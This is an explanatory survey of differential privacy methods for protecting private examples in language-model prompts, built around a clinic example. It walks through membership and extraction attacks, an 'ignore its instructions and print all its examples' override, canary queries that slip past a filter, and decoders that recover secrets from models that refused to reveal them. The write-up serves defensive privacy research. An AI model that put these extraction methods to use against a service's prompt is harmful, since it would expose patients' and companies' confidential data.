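Differential privacy uses randomness to limit how much one record can change an answer. The clinic could randomise the examples in its prompt, the way it combines several answers, or the choice of each word. Where it adds the randomness affects how many questions the tool can answer before its privacy budget runs out, and exactly what the guarantee covers.

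### Artificial examples in place of real ones

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a few artificial demonstrations from the private collection. The service then puts only these in its prompts, so answering more questions causes no further privacy loss.

The model writes each artificial example one token at a time:

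1. The method draws a fresh random set of private records with the label that the new example should have, such as news stories about sport.
2. It divides them into $M$ groups and puts each group in its own prompt, followed by the text written so far.
3. For each prompt, the model calculates the probabilities $p_i$ of the next token. In most of the tests, the method kept only the 100 tokens that the model considered likeliest without any private records.
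4. The method averages the probabilities, adds noise, and takes the token with the highest result.

With Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, the result is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

For each token, a record is in at most one group, so it can change only one of the $M$ sets of probabilities. In the tests on encyclopedia entries, $M$ was 40, so a word that was likely under only one prompt could gain at most $1/40 = 0.025$ in the average. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise on each averaged probability had a standard deviation of about 0.022. Noise this large can hide one patient's blood count, but a word that is likely under most of the prompts will usually remain likely.

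To calculate the total privacy loss, Tang and colleagues take the loss for one token, reduce it to account for the random draw, and add it up over the maximum number of tokens. The draw reduces the loss most when the collection is large. For the encyclopedia entries, each token used 80 of at least 40,000 records on the topic, and $\varepsilon = 1$ required a $\sigma$ of 0.63. For a collection of 2,953 questions about films, $\sigma$ had to be 1.08, even though the examples were limited to 20 tokens instead of 100. The clinic has 2,600 consultations and needs much longer examples, so it would probably need still more noise.

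The method also exposes the real records to the model that writes the examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that a company could use a model it trusts for this step, such as an open one, and send only the artificial examples to an outside provider. They estimated that generating one encyclopedia example would cost $0.45 with GPT-3 Babbage and $18.09 with the larger Davinci.

### Less noise where the prompts agree

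The noise in this method has to cover the worst case, in which one record completely changes its group's probabilities. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning*, found that the probabilities are usually similar across groups. When each group's set of probabilities is treated as a point in space, a ball with a radius of 0.05 to 0.15 is enough to hold 80% of the points, while covering every possible set takes a radius of about 0.71.

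AdaDPSyn uses this agreement to reduce the noise. It makes a private estimate of how small the ball can be and calculates a noisy average of the points. It then checks, again with noise, whether at least 55% of the points lie close to that average. If they do, it moves any point outside the ball to its edge and averages again. One record can now move a point by no more than the width of the smaller ball, so the new average needs less noise.

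The estimate of the radius and the check both use private data, so they consume part of the budget. Gao and colleagues keep track of the cost with Rényi differential privacy, a measure of privacy loss that adds up neatly over many steps and converts to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at the end. They compared the two methods using Llama 2 (7B) to write four examples for each task. These are the percentages of correct answers:

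| Task | Examples written without private data | Fixed noise, ε = 1 | Adaptive noise, ε = 1 | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 61.4 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Question types | 59.4 | 62.5 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Film genres | 13.6 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Film directors | 52.3 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 79.3 |

The private records improved results substantially in the film tasks but very little in the news task. On film genres, the benefit had disappeared by $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where accuracy was 13.8%.

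A better model may not need the private records. In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-3 Davinci classified 90.4% of encyclopedia entries correctly with examples it had generated itself and 87.2% with differentially private ones at $\varepsilon = 4$. The clinic should check whether generated examples would work as well before it spends money and gives up accuracy to protect its consultations.

Using more artificial examples can also make up for their lower quality. Google Research's *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* reports that GPT-3 did better with 64 artificial examples than with four real ones.

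### Attacks on artificial examples

Both teams tested their methods with Duan and colleagues' attack, which uses the model's probabilities. Tang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 with one real encyclopedia entry in the prompt, and 0.51 with an artificial entry at every $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 8. Gao and colleagues measured 0.77 for real entries and close to chance for artificial ones.

These tests give little evidence about whether the noise itself protects the records. In the comparison with real entries, the real-entry prompt contained the record under attack, while an artificial entry blends many records. Artificial entries written without noise might also have resisted the attack, but the teams did not include any in the comparison. Each artificial entry also draws only on records about one of 14 topics. Unless the researchers matched the members they tested to the topics in the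 prompt, most of those members had no influence on the prompt, so an attack had nothing to detect.

Wen and colleagues tested artificial demonstrations against their own attacks, but they used only one private record. The resulting text was gibberish, such as "Users Admin ApollosemblingIC negatives direct@GetMapping". With no other records to reinforce the same word choices, the noise probably determined most of the words. The examples that Tang and colleagues print are readable, but bland and sometimes wrong. One begins "The company was founded in 1883 by a group of German immigrants". Another describes Thomas Jefferson, who died in 1826, as helping to found the Democratic Party in 1828.

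The Repeat attack did little better than guessing against the gibberish, because the prompt contained none of the record's words to copy. Random letters would have protected the record from Repeat just as well and been about as useful to the model as the gibberish was. The result therefore doesn't show how well Repeat would work against readable artificial examples.

The Brainwash attack, which repeats a wrong label until the model accepts it, still had an advantage of 0.228, or about 61% of verdicts right. Wen and colleagues don't explain how it worked without any recognisable text. The label may be the reason, because the method of Tang and colleagues takes it as given and protects only the choice of words. If the artificial demonstration had the same label as the real one, it could have made the model slower to abandon that label. An advantage of 0.228 is also consistent with differential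 privacy, since the general limit allows it at any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.46.

Wen and colleagues then added the two defences they had tested separately. One instructs the model not to mention the examples, and the other uses a second model to rewrite each reply. The instruction further weakened Brainwash but barely affected Repeat, while the rewriting further weakened Repeat. With all three defences, the advantage of the hybrid attack, which combines Repeat and Brainwash, fell from 0.59 to 0.11, or from about 80% to about 56% accuracy.

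Each defence stopped something that another missed, which supports the advice to defend the data, the instructions and the output together. But only the artificial examples have a formal guarantee, and they were useless as examples in this test. A clinic with readable artificial examples might not get the same reduction.

### A noisy vote among several answers

The clinic could also keep its real consultations in the prompts and add noise when it combines the answers. Wu and colleagues draw random records for each question, divide them among several prompts, and collect one answer from each. When the answers are labels, the service counts the votes, adds Gaussian noise to each count, and returns the label with the highest noisy count. One record can change at most one prompt's vote, so moderate noise can hide its effect.

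The main tests of voting used ten prompts of four examples each and set $\varepsilon$ to cover 10,000 questions in total. With GPT-3 Babbage, accuracy on news topics was 75.5% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 81.9% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Voting among ten prompts without noise got 82.2%, and a single prompt averaged 68.8%. The private vote could beat a single prompt because voting reduces the effect of a bad set of examples. On question types, however, no version got more than 27%, compared with 23% for a prompt with no examples.

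Voting on whole answers doesn't work for free text. Voting on every token would, but the privacy loss would grow with the length of the answer. Wu and colleagues tried two other ways to combine paragraphs.

In the embedding method, the service converts each answer into an embedding and calculates a noisy average. It then has the model write a set of answers without any private examples and returns the one whose embedding is closest to that average. Because the private records only influence which of these answers the user sees, the method is a strong barrier to copying, but it also can't supply a fact that the model wouldn't have produced without the records.

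In the keyword method, the service builds an answer from the most frequent words, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' ensemble, but it selects them privately, according to how many answers contain each one. Choosing 20 words in 20 separate noisy steps would use the budget 20 times. In one version, Wu and colleagues avoid this by making a single noisy choice among all possible ranked lists of words. Another version depends on the gap between the last word on the list and the first word left out. If that gap is more than two votes, one record can't change which words are on the list, so the service can release the list without noise. The gap depends on private data, so the service has to test it privately, and sometimes the test fails.

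They compared these methods on questions about the text of scanned documents. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 |
| One real example, no protection | 50.7 |
| Embeddings, ε = 1 | 37.8 |
| Keywords, ε = 1 | 59.9 |
| Keywords, no noise | 62.4 |

The keyword method did well here partly because the answers were short. Doctors' replies are harder to rebuild from a list of words. When Joo and colleagues tried a version of the keyword method on medical questions at $\varepsilon = 1$, one answer to a 27-year-old woman with a pounding heart suggested that her symptoms might be related to nicotine, although she had not mentioned smoking.

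### Choosing among public answers

Joo and colleagues designed their medical tool to avoid rebuilding sentences from keywords. Besides the 2,600 consultations that they treated as private, they set aside 1,300 as public, and the tool uses both:

1. It draws random examples from both collections and puts them in separate prompts, usually 100 private prompts and 100 public ones.
2. The model answers the user's question with each prompt.
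3. The tool converts all the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones with a private clustering method. This method adds noise when it decides where to split the answers, counts the answers in each group and calculates the centre of each group.
4. For each of the largest groups, the tool finds the answer closest to the centre among those from the public prompts.
5. The model sees the top three of these answers, together with one public example, and writes the final reply.

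The last two steps use only public text and the noisy results of the clustering, so they cause no further privacy loss. They also prevent the user from seeing the answers generated from the private prompts. Even with a very large $\varepsilon$, a private prompt that copied a patient's letter word for word would affect only the clustering. The near-perfect copies that Joo and colleagues print as successful attacks therefore more likely came from the undefended model.

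The privacy loss adds up with each question, and Joo and colleagues account for the different kinds of noise separately. Their guarantee has two weaknesses. They treat the number of records and a measure of spacing used in the clustering as public, although the original clustering method uses part of its privacy budget to protect them. They also set $\delta$ to 0.000256, or one divided by the total of 3,900 records, including the public ones. That is only about a third less than $1/2600$, the $\delta$ that would permit publishing a random consultation in full.

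The private consultations did not improve the answers much. These are the scores for the medical questions, with GPT-4o as the judge on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Version | ROUGE-1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Four public examples from another medical website | 28.3 | 2.75 |
| Private clustering, ε = 1 | 25.9 | 2.82 |
| Private clustering, ε = 8 | 27.0 | 3.11 |
| Clustering without noise | 30.7 | 3.24 |
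| Four private examples, no protection | 29.0 | 2.86 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the judge scored the private tool slightly higher than a prompt with only public examples, but the tool's answers shared fewer words with the real doctors' replies. Some of the improvement in the judge's score may have come from combining many answers, or from the 1,300 public consultations, which came from the same website as the private ones. Measuring what the private records contributed would require running the same system without any of the private prompts.

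### The repeat attack on the private tool

Joo and colleagues ran the repeat attack on a smaller version of the tool, with ten prompts of two examples each. They compared it with a single prompt of 20 private examples and with the same ensemble without noise. They tested 40 members against 40 non-members, and then against 160 non-members. The private versions had $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 3 and 8.

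In the main test, with a GPT model, the AUROC stayed around or below 0.6 at all three privacy levels. But the ensemble without noise scored 0.592 with 160 non-members, so much of the protection came from combining the answers, as Joo and colleagues also argue. Using public answers may have helped too, if the version without noise also returned only those.

They repeated the test with an open model, Llama-8B-Instruct, and give all the AUROCs:

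| Version | 40 non-members | 160 non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no protection | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Ensemble, no noise | 0.624 | 0.588 |
| Ensemble, ε = 8 | 0.593 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble, ε = 3 | 0.558 | 0.538 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 0.532 | 0.533 |

With 160 non-members, combining the answers lowered the AUROC by 0.145, and the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered it by another 0.055. With 40 non-members, each reduction was about 0.09. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the noise lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.03.

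The AUROC falls steadily as the noise increases, as expected if the noise works. However, with so few records, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.06, so the test can't reliably distinguish the ensemble without noise from the ensemble at $\varepsilon = 8$. Even the ensemble at $\varepsilon = 1$ is not clearly different from the one without noise.

The attack was also weak, with an AUROC of only 0.714 against an undefended prompt, which leaves little room to show that a defence works. A stronger attack might have found more leakage in the ensemble without noise, which has no formal protection, or at $\varepsilon = 8$, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

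### Randomness in every word

Language models already sample words at random, and a service can use that randomness as its privacy noise. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) does this to write synthetic documents such as hospital discharge notes.

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible token a score called a logit. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e$, or about 2.7. InvisibleInk takes $B$ private records and calculates a set of logits $\phi_i$ with each record in the prompt, and another set $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ with none. The difference shows how much a record changes the model's preferences. The method limits this difference to the range from $-C$ to $C$ and averages over the records:

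$$\bar{\phi} = \phi_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}}).$$

It then picks the next token at random according to $\bar{\phi}$. One record can change a token's averaged logit by at most $C/B$.

An earlier method limited the whole logit, which also reflects the grammar and vocabulary the model has learned, so it needed a limit of about 8. Vinod and colleagues found that the differences were much smaller, with more than 95% of them within about 1 of zero. The smaller limit lets them generate text of similar quality with about an eighth as many records, and so an eighth as many model calls.

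InvisibleInk also avoids very unlikely tokens, which can ruin a long text. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens would normally do this, but if the list depended on private records, a single record could change a token's probability from zero to a positive number, which violates differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$ with $\delta = 0$. InvisibleInk therefore builds the list from the public logits and extends it slightly beyond 100 to include any token that a single record's limited influence could bring into the top 100. This adds only about ten tokens.

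For a text of up to $T$ tokens, written at temperature $\tau$ (a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises), the privacy loss is

$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2 B^2 \tau^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is another measure of privacy loss that converts to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If $T = 500$, $C = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, then 31 records per text give an $\varepsilon$ of about 4, and seven records give an $\varepsilon$ of about 22. Doubling the number of records cuts $\rho$ to a quarter, while doubling the length of the text only doubles $\rho$.

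The guarantee protects each whole record. It covers all the artificial texts together, because each record contributes to only one of them. This would also limit the clinic to 83 texts, since it has 2,600 consultations and each text uses 31. The clinic would also have to use a model whose logits it can access, which rules out many commercial services.

Vinod and colleagues measured quality with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. With 31 discharge notes per text, InvisibleInk scored 75.0% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 69.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The model without private notes scored 68.6%, so the notes had hardly any measurable effect at $\varepsilon = 1$. This is expected when the budget is small, because the limit $C$ shrinks and the output approaches that of the public model. A failed repeat attack on such text would be no surprise, since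 the text would contain very little of the private notes.

### Protecting only the marked words

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects chosen words within a document. A hospital, for example, could use it to paraphrase patient notes before putting them in a searchable collection. Software first marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. The language model then reads one version of the note with all the sensitive words removed and further versions that each restore one group.

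For every new token, the method mixes the probabilities from each restored version with those from the version without any sensitive words:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{private}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{public}}.$$

The method searches for the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public probabilities. If the date makes little difference to the next word, $\lambda$ can be close to 1. If the model is about to write the date itself, $\lambda$ has to be small. The method then averages the mixtures for all the groups and samples the next token from the result. With three groups, this takes four model calls per token, but they can run in parallel.

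The guarantee compares a document with the same document minus one group of marked words, so it doesn't hide whether the document is in the collection. If the clinic paraphrases the woman's message about the tremor in her left hand and marks only her name and the date, her employer, who has the original, could still recognise the description of the tremor and conclude that the message is in the collection. The guarantee also depends on the marking software finding every sensitive word and on no group giving away another. Thareja and colleagues assume both, although a date of birth reveals an age.

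Their measure of leakage makes a correction that many extraction tests lack. The attacker has the paraphrase, the original document without the group under attack, and a list of candidates for the missing words. The attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{paraphrase}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no paraphrase}).$$

An attacker who guesses among five equally likely candidates without seeing the paraphrase is right 20% of the time, so an attack that is right 30% of the time has an advantage of 10 percentage points. If the rest of the document contains clues, such as a drug that doctors prescribe for only one disease, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the paraphrase is higher, and researchers have to measure it.

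The paper's settings also make $\varepsilon$ hard to interpret. Thareja and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy of order 2 and a $\delta$ of 0.001. With these values, the conversion formula they quote adds $\ln(1000)$, or about 6.9, to $\varepsilon$, even if the sensitive words had no effect. An $\varepsilon$ of 7 from this formula could describe a paraphrase that reveals almost nothing, so comparing it with an $\varepsilon$ of 7 from another method would be misleading. The $\delta$ is also large for a hospital, which might paraphrase many thousands of notes.

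### Searching the private collection

All the methods that protect whole records work best when many records support the same answer. The ensembles and the artificial examples of Tang and colleagues also rely on drawing records at random, so a service that searches by meaning loses the benefit of the random draw.

The loss is large over many questions. In the voting tests by Wu and colleagues, ten prompts of four examples used 40 records out of 8,000, so each record had a 0.5% chance of affecting an answer. Suppose an answer has an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for the records in the prompts. The random draw reduces this to about 0.0086. Over 10,000 answers, with a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, the total is about 4.9 under the composition formula from the previous section. If a search instead retrieves the same patient's record every time, that record's total is more than 5,000.

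A search can also break the assumption that one record affects only one prompt. Suppose the clinic retrieves the 40 closest consultations, puts the top four in one prompt, the next four in another, and so on. If it deletes the closest consultation, all the others move up one place, and every prompt changes. Enough noise to hide a change in one vote is then too little. Putting one record in each prompt avoids most of this problem, since a deletion then replaces just one record. The clinic could also retrieve every consultation above a fixed level of similarity, so that deleting one doesn't affect the rest.

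With a fixed level of similarity, the clinic could keep a separate privacy budget for each consultation and reduce it only when that consultation is retrieved. The clinic would have to keep the remaining budgets secret, because they show which consultations matched earlier questions. It would also have to stop using a consultation once its budget ran out, and the most useful consultations would run out first.

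Adding noise to the search does not protect the text it retrieves. The clinic could shorten its embeddings by random projection, which multiplies each one by a matrix of random numbers, and then add noise to the result. This could limit what someone learns from the embeddings, or make it less certain which consultation the search returns. But the model would still receive the retrieved consultation word for word and could copy it into the reply. The clinic also needs a private method for generating an answer from the retrieved records.

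Even a perfect method of this kind could not reliably answer a question whose answer appears in only one document, and employees often search a company's documents for such facts. If the model would guess the fact 1% of the time without the document, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ and with a negligible $\delta$, it can give the fact at most 2.7% of the time with the document. This limit protects the fact from attackers, but it also keeps employees from finding it. Record-level privacy suits questions such as what doctors usually recommend for palpitations, where dozens of consultations contain similar advice.

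For questions like that, the clinic could instead search a differentially private set of artificial consultations without adding to the privacy loss. But the closest match would be an artificial patient with common symptoms, mostly without the unusual details that make a real consultation worth retrieving.

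## Auditing a defended system for leaks the attack misses

When Joo and colleagues ran the repeat attack on their private medical tool, they averaged the results over 40 members, which can hide a few people whose records leak completely. Suppose the clinic's tool leaks 26 of its 2,600 consultations, perhaps because those patients have rare diseases, and reveals nothing about the rest. The attack's AUROC would be $0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.505$, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A random sample of 40 consultations would miss all 26 about two-thirds of the time.

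The guarantee of differential privacy (DP) covers every record, including the most exposed one. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) say that the attacks of Wen and colleagues measure average-case leakage, the privacy loss over ordinary or randomly chosen examples. Choi and colleagues instead tried to measure worst-case leakage, the greatest loss for any example, including one an auditor has designed to be easy to detect.

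A repeat attack can also fail just because the chatbot replies to the patient's opening words instead of continuing them, even if the whole letter is in its context.

### Planting a canary

A canary is an artificial record that an auditor plants in the private data to test whether its presence can be detected. Auditors developed the technique for training data, where it takes a lot of computation. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard audit inserts a canary into far more than 100 training runs. When the private data is in a prompt instead, each run takes only a few model calls.

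ContextLeak works like this:

1. The auditor's software tosses a fair coin. On heads, it replaces one of the private examples with the canary.
2. The auditor sends the system a query written for that canary.
3. They guess from the output whether the canary was there, without seeing the result of the toss.
4. They repeat this with the same canary and query, usually 100 times in total, and count the errors.

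The most reliable canary was a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, which the model is very unlikely to have seen anywhere else. Choi and colleagues also tried strings of rare word pieces and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west. The auditor words queries about the canary so that the model should give one answer if the canary is in its context and another if it isn't. One changed label is enough to show a leak, so the auditor doesn't need to recover any text.

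When the system uses DP, ContextLeak inspects the noisy vote counts or the noisy average embedding, while a user sees only the winning label or the chosen sentence. The DP guarantee also covers these intermediate results, so inspecting them is a fair test of the guarantee, but it may overstate what an outsider could learn.

### From error rates to a bound on ε

DP limits the true-positive rate (TPR) that any attack can reach at a given false-positive rate (FPR). An auditor can use the same limit in reverse. If an attack achieves certain error rates, $\varepsilon$ must be large enough to allow them. Ignoring $\delta$, this gives

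$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose the auditor detects the canary in half of the runs that contain it and wrongly reports it in a tenth of the others. The first term is $\ln(0.5/0.1) = \ln 5$, or about 1.6, and the second is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.6. The lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two, 1.6. If the company had promised $\varepsilon = 1$, something would be wrong, because under that guarantee an attack with this false-positive rate can find at most 27% of canaries.

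If the company had promised $\varepsilon = 3$, the system would pass. But a better canary or query might reveal more leakage, so an audit can only disprove a guarantee.

The calculation also assumes that the measured rates are exact. In 100 runs, the example's rates would mean about 25 detections in 50 runs with the canary and 5 false alarms in 50 runs without it. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as close as 35.5% and 21.8%, which supports an $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.5. With 5,000 runs of each kind, the same measured rates would support an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5.

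Choi and colleagues use the measured rates without this correction and choose the detection threshold that gives the best accuracy. Their numbers are therefore estimates, not guaranteed lower bounds. Some of their tests showed slight leakage at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the private examples never reach the model, and they attribute this to chance.

### What ContextLeak found

Choi and colleagues audited three defenses that require no noise. Two were instructions to the model not to disclose its examples, based on winning entries in a competition to defend secrets in prompts. The third was a filter in which GPT-5 compared each reply with the prompt and blocked any reply that leaked examples.

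The filter stopped an ordinary attack that told the model to ignore its instructions and print all its examples, but it missed the canary queries, which revealed the canary's presence almost perfectly on all three models tested: Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen2.5 (72B) and GPT-4.1. The reply to a canary query can be a single label, which a filter that looks for copied examples would not block.

They also audited two of the DP methods by Wu and colleagues, one that takes a noisy vote among several answers and one that chooses an answer by its embedding. The estimated $\varepsilon$ rose steadily with the guaranteed $\varepsilon$. For the noisy vote, the estimate was between 0.54 and 0.74 when the guarantee was 1, and about 2 when the guarantee was 8.

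The DP methods reduced the quality of the answers. Private voting recovered most of the accuracy it could reach by an estimated $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, then stopped improving. The embedding method hardly improved at any $\varepsilon$, because it can only return an answer that the model wrote without the private examples. Even without noise, both methods did worse than an ordinary prompt. The instructions and the filter barely reduced quality, but they had failed to hide the canary. Choi and colleagues chose tasks where examples clearly help. Examples barely helped on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

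Without noise, DP sets no limit on the leakage, but the estimates still reached only 2.2 to 2.8. Choi and colleagues then varied the number of prompts in the ensemble. With one prompt, the estimate was close to the theoretical value, while larger ensembles partly hid the canary even without noise. Model mistakes may partly explain this. If each prompt without the canary wrongly gives the canary's label 2% of the time, the auditor sees a false vote in 2% of runs with one prompt, but at least one false vote in 18% of runs with ten.

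This agrees with the earlier experiments in which ensembles without noise weakened attacks. But in another test in the same paper, Choi and colleagues varied the number of prompts in the embedding method, and this made little difference to how often the auditor guessed correctly. They concluded from this that splitting up the examples does not mask the canary, and they don't reconcile the two results. A company shouldn't rely on an ensemble alone to hide an unusual record.

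Like a failed repeat attack, a failed canary audit can mislead. Even without noise, the query didn't get Llama 3.1 (8B) to reveal the canary in its context, and the auditor guessed correctly only 50% to 53% of the time. Choi and colleagues think small models are too poor at following instructions to carry out the query.

### A tighter audit of private voting

Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, audited the same two methods with the same small Llama model and found much more leakage. They also audited Wu and colleagues' keyword method and a method that combines the probabilities of labels.

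The auditor builds and controls the whole system, so they can separate the model's answers from the noise. They run the model 10,000 times without noise and save the votes or embeddings. They then draw from these saved results and add fresh noise 400,000 times, which takes almost no compute. This works best when the model always picks its most likely token, since its answers then barely change between runs. The same saved results work for every value of $\varepsilon$, which made auditing five values 4.3 to 5.5 times faster. All estimates include a correction for chance at 95% confidence.

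In the table below, both audits use the noisy intermediate results. The ranges for ContextLeak cover two datasets and three models, and those for SnapAudit cover two datasets.

| Promised ε | Voting, ContextLeak | Voting, SnapAudit | Embeddings, ContextLeak | Embeddings, SnapAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.59–0.87 | 0.65–0.68 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.06 | 1.94–1.95 | 1.05–1.23 | 1.34–1.41 |
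| 4 | 1.41–1.57 | 3.93–3.95 | 1.63–1.72 | 2.72–2.84 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.03 | 7.92 | 2.07–2.16 | 5.46–5.65 |

At a promised $\varepsilon$ of 8, the two audits of voting seem to contradict each other. But most of the difference comes from how they convert error rates into $\varepsilon$. Xia and colleagues know that the noise is Gaussian, so they can work out how many standard deviations the canary shifts the noisy result:

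$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For the earlier example, with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, $\mu$ is 1.28. At their $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.8, while ContextLeak's formula gives 1.6 for the same rates. The Gaussian calculation is higher because it also accounts for rare outputs that give much stronger evidence than typical outputs do.

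ContextLeak's formula could not have produced an estimate near 8, however good the attack. At $\varepsilon = 8$, Xia and colleagues calculate that the noise on each vote count needs a standard deviation of 0.85. Even a perfect detector of one changed vote would then find only about 65% of canaries at the 10% false-positive rate that Choi and colleagues used. With those rates, ContextLeak's formula gives 1.9, about what Choi and colleagues measured. ContextLeak suggests that the gap between promised and measured $\varepsilon$ shows how pessimistic formal guarantees can be, but SnapAudit's results show that the guarantee for private voting is close to exact.

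ContextLeak's formula is still useful because it doesn't depend on the type of noise. It also works when the defense is an instruction or a filter, where the Gaussian calculation doesn't apply.

SnapAudit also shows that an auditor does not need to see the intermediate results. With only the final label, the estimate for voting at $\varepsilon = 8$ was still 7.87 to 7.88. For the embedding method, some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable in practice. The proof allows for a record that changes an answer's embedding to its exact opposite, a distance of 2. But the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" are only 0.7 apart, and the most distant pair of sentences that Xia and colleagues found was just over 1.5 apart.

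Choi and colleagues' audit requires swapping records in and out and seeing the noisy results, and Xia and colleagues' audit requires control of the whole system. A company could run either audit on its own service, but neither describes what an ordinary visitor to the clinic's website could do.

Xia and colleagues used ordinary examples drawn at random from each dataset, not strange canaries. Without noise, a direct question about one of these examples gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all four methods. Weak results from the repeat attack may therefore reflect its query more than how well ordinary records are hidden. When they added a filter that uses a second model to detect suspicious queries, the AUROC of the direct question fell to 0.50 for the keyword method. Asking whether the context contained anything similar in meaning brought it back to 1.00.

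Their audit also found two errors in the published DP methods. The formula that Wu and colleagues used to set the noise for voting gives too little noise when $\varepsilon$ is large. A system with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 16 had a measured $\varepsilon$ of about 17.3. This was the largest $\varepsilon$ tested, and the only one where the measured value exceeded the claim. The embedding method's proof underestimates the effect of one record, but only when the ensemble has a single prompt. In that case, a system with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8 had a measured $\varepsilon$ between 12 and 13.

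Programming mistakes can also break a privacy guarantee. Xia and colleagues deliberately gave the noise generator the variance instead of the standard deviation. The audit measured an $\varepsilon$ of 9.6, above the promised 8. A company could not detect a mistake like this from a repeat attack with an AUROC of 0.55.

### Secrets in harmless answers

ContextLeak's queries ask about the canary openly, so a model that refuses to answer them would pass the audit. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) shows that secrets can be recovered even from models that refuse. The researchers put a random number in a model's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and then made harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers. All eight commercial models they tested refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

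The researchers trained a small language model, the decoder, to work out the secret from the harmless answers. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 times, it recovered all four digits 82% of the time with Claude and 44% with Gemini. The Claude result required requests that built on the digits already recovered, and fixed requests lowered Claude's rate to 44%. These are the best results across many kinds of request and several decoders.

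Models seem to leak the secret by trying to hide it. In a list of 1,000 uniformly random two-digit numbers, each value from 00 to 99 should appear about ten times. If a model told to protect 42 never writes 42, its absence is easy to notice. Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance suppression. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more, though this mainly separated the leaky models from the resistant ones. When the researchers put several numbers in the context, the decoder recovered only the protected one and did no better than chance on the others.

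More forceful instructions often made the leak worse. For two-digit secrets and Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64% of digits right when a long, formal policy protected the number, and 5% when the instruction was just to keep it private. The decoder was trained using a third instruction, so it did not need the exact wording of the one it was tested on. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every instruction.

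Similarity scores would not detect this leak, because the answers leave the secret out. A list that avoids 4271 looks like any other list of random numbers, and a check for matching text would score it lower than a list that happened to contain 4271. The decoder has to learn from thousands of examples how the answers differ from those the same model gives with other secrets, so a filter that checks one reply at a time would find nothing.

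Besides the numbers a model avoids, the rest of its text can reveal the secret. Fairoze and colleagues also used real users' requests and removed every digit from the answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified a one-digit secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The attack depends on some strong assumptions. The attacker must know how many digits the secret has. The instructions must also single out the protected value, because a general request to be discreet about patients' letters gives the model no particular value to avoid. Finally, the attacker must know which model the service uses and collect answers from it to train a decoder. This would cost about $5,000 for four-digit secrets and Claude Opus 4.6, but the same decoder could then work against many services that use the model.

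Fairoze and colleagues report that two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked no more than chance for secrets of four digits or more, though both leaked some one-digit secrets. But they also report that seven of the eight models, all except GPT-5.4 nano, gave away the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time. That includes Grok, which doesn't fit the first result. GPT-5.4 nano avoided the protected number much less than the leaky models did, so its resistance may come from following the instruction less closely.

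A secret word can leak in a similar way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but when the secret was "violin", one model wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow. When a model was later given two of its stories and the secret word for one of them, it picked the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

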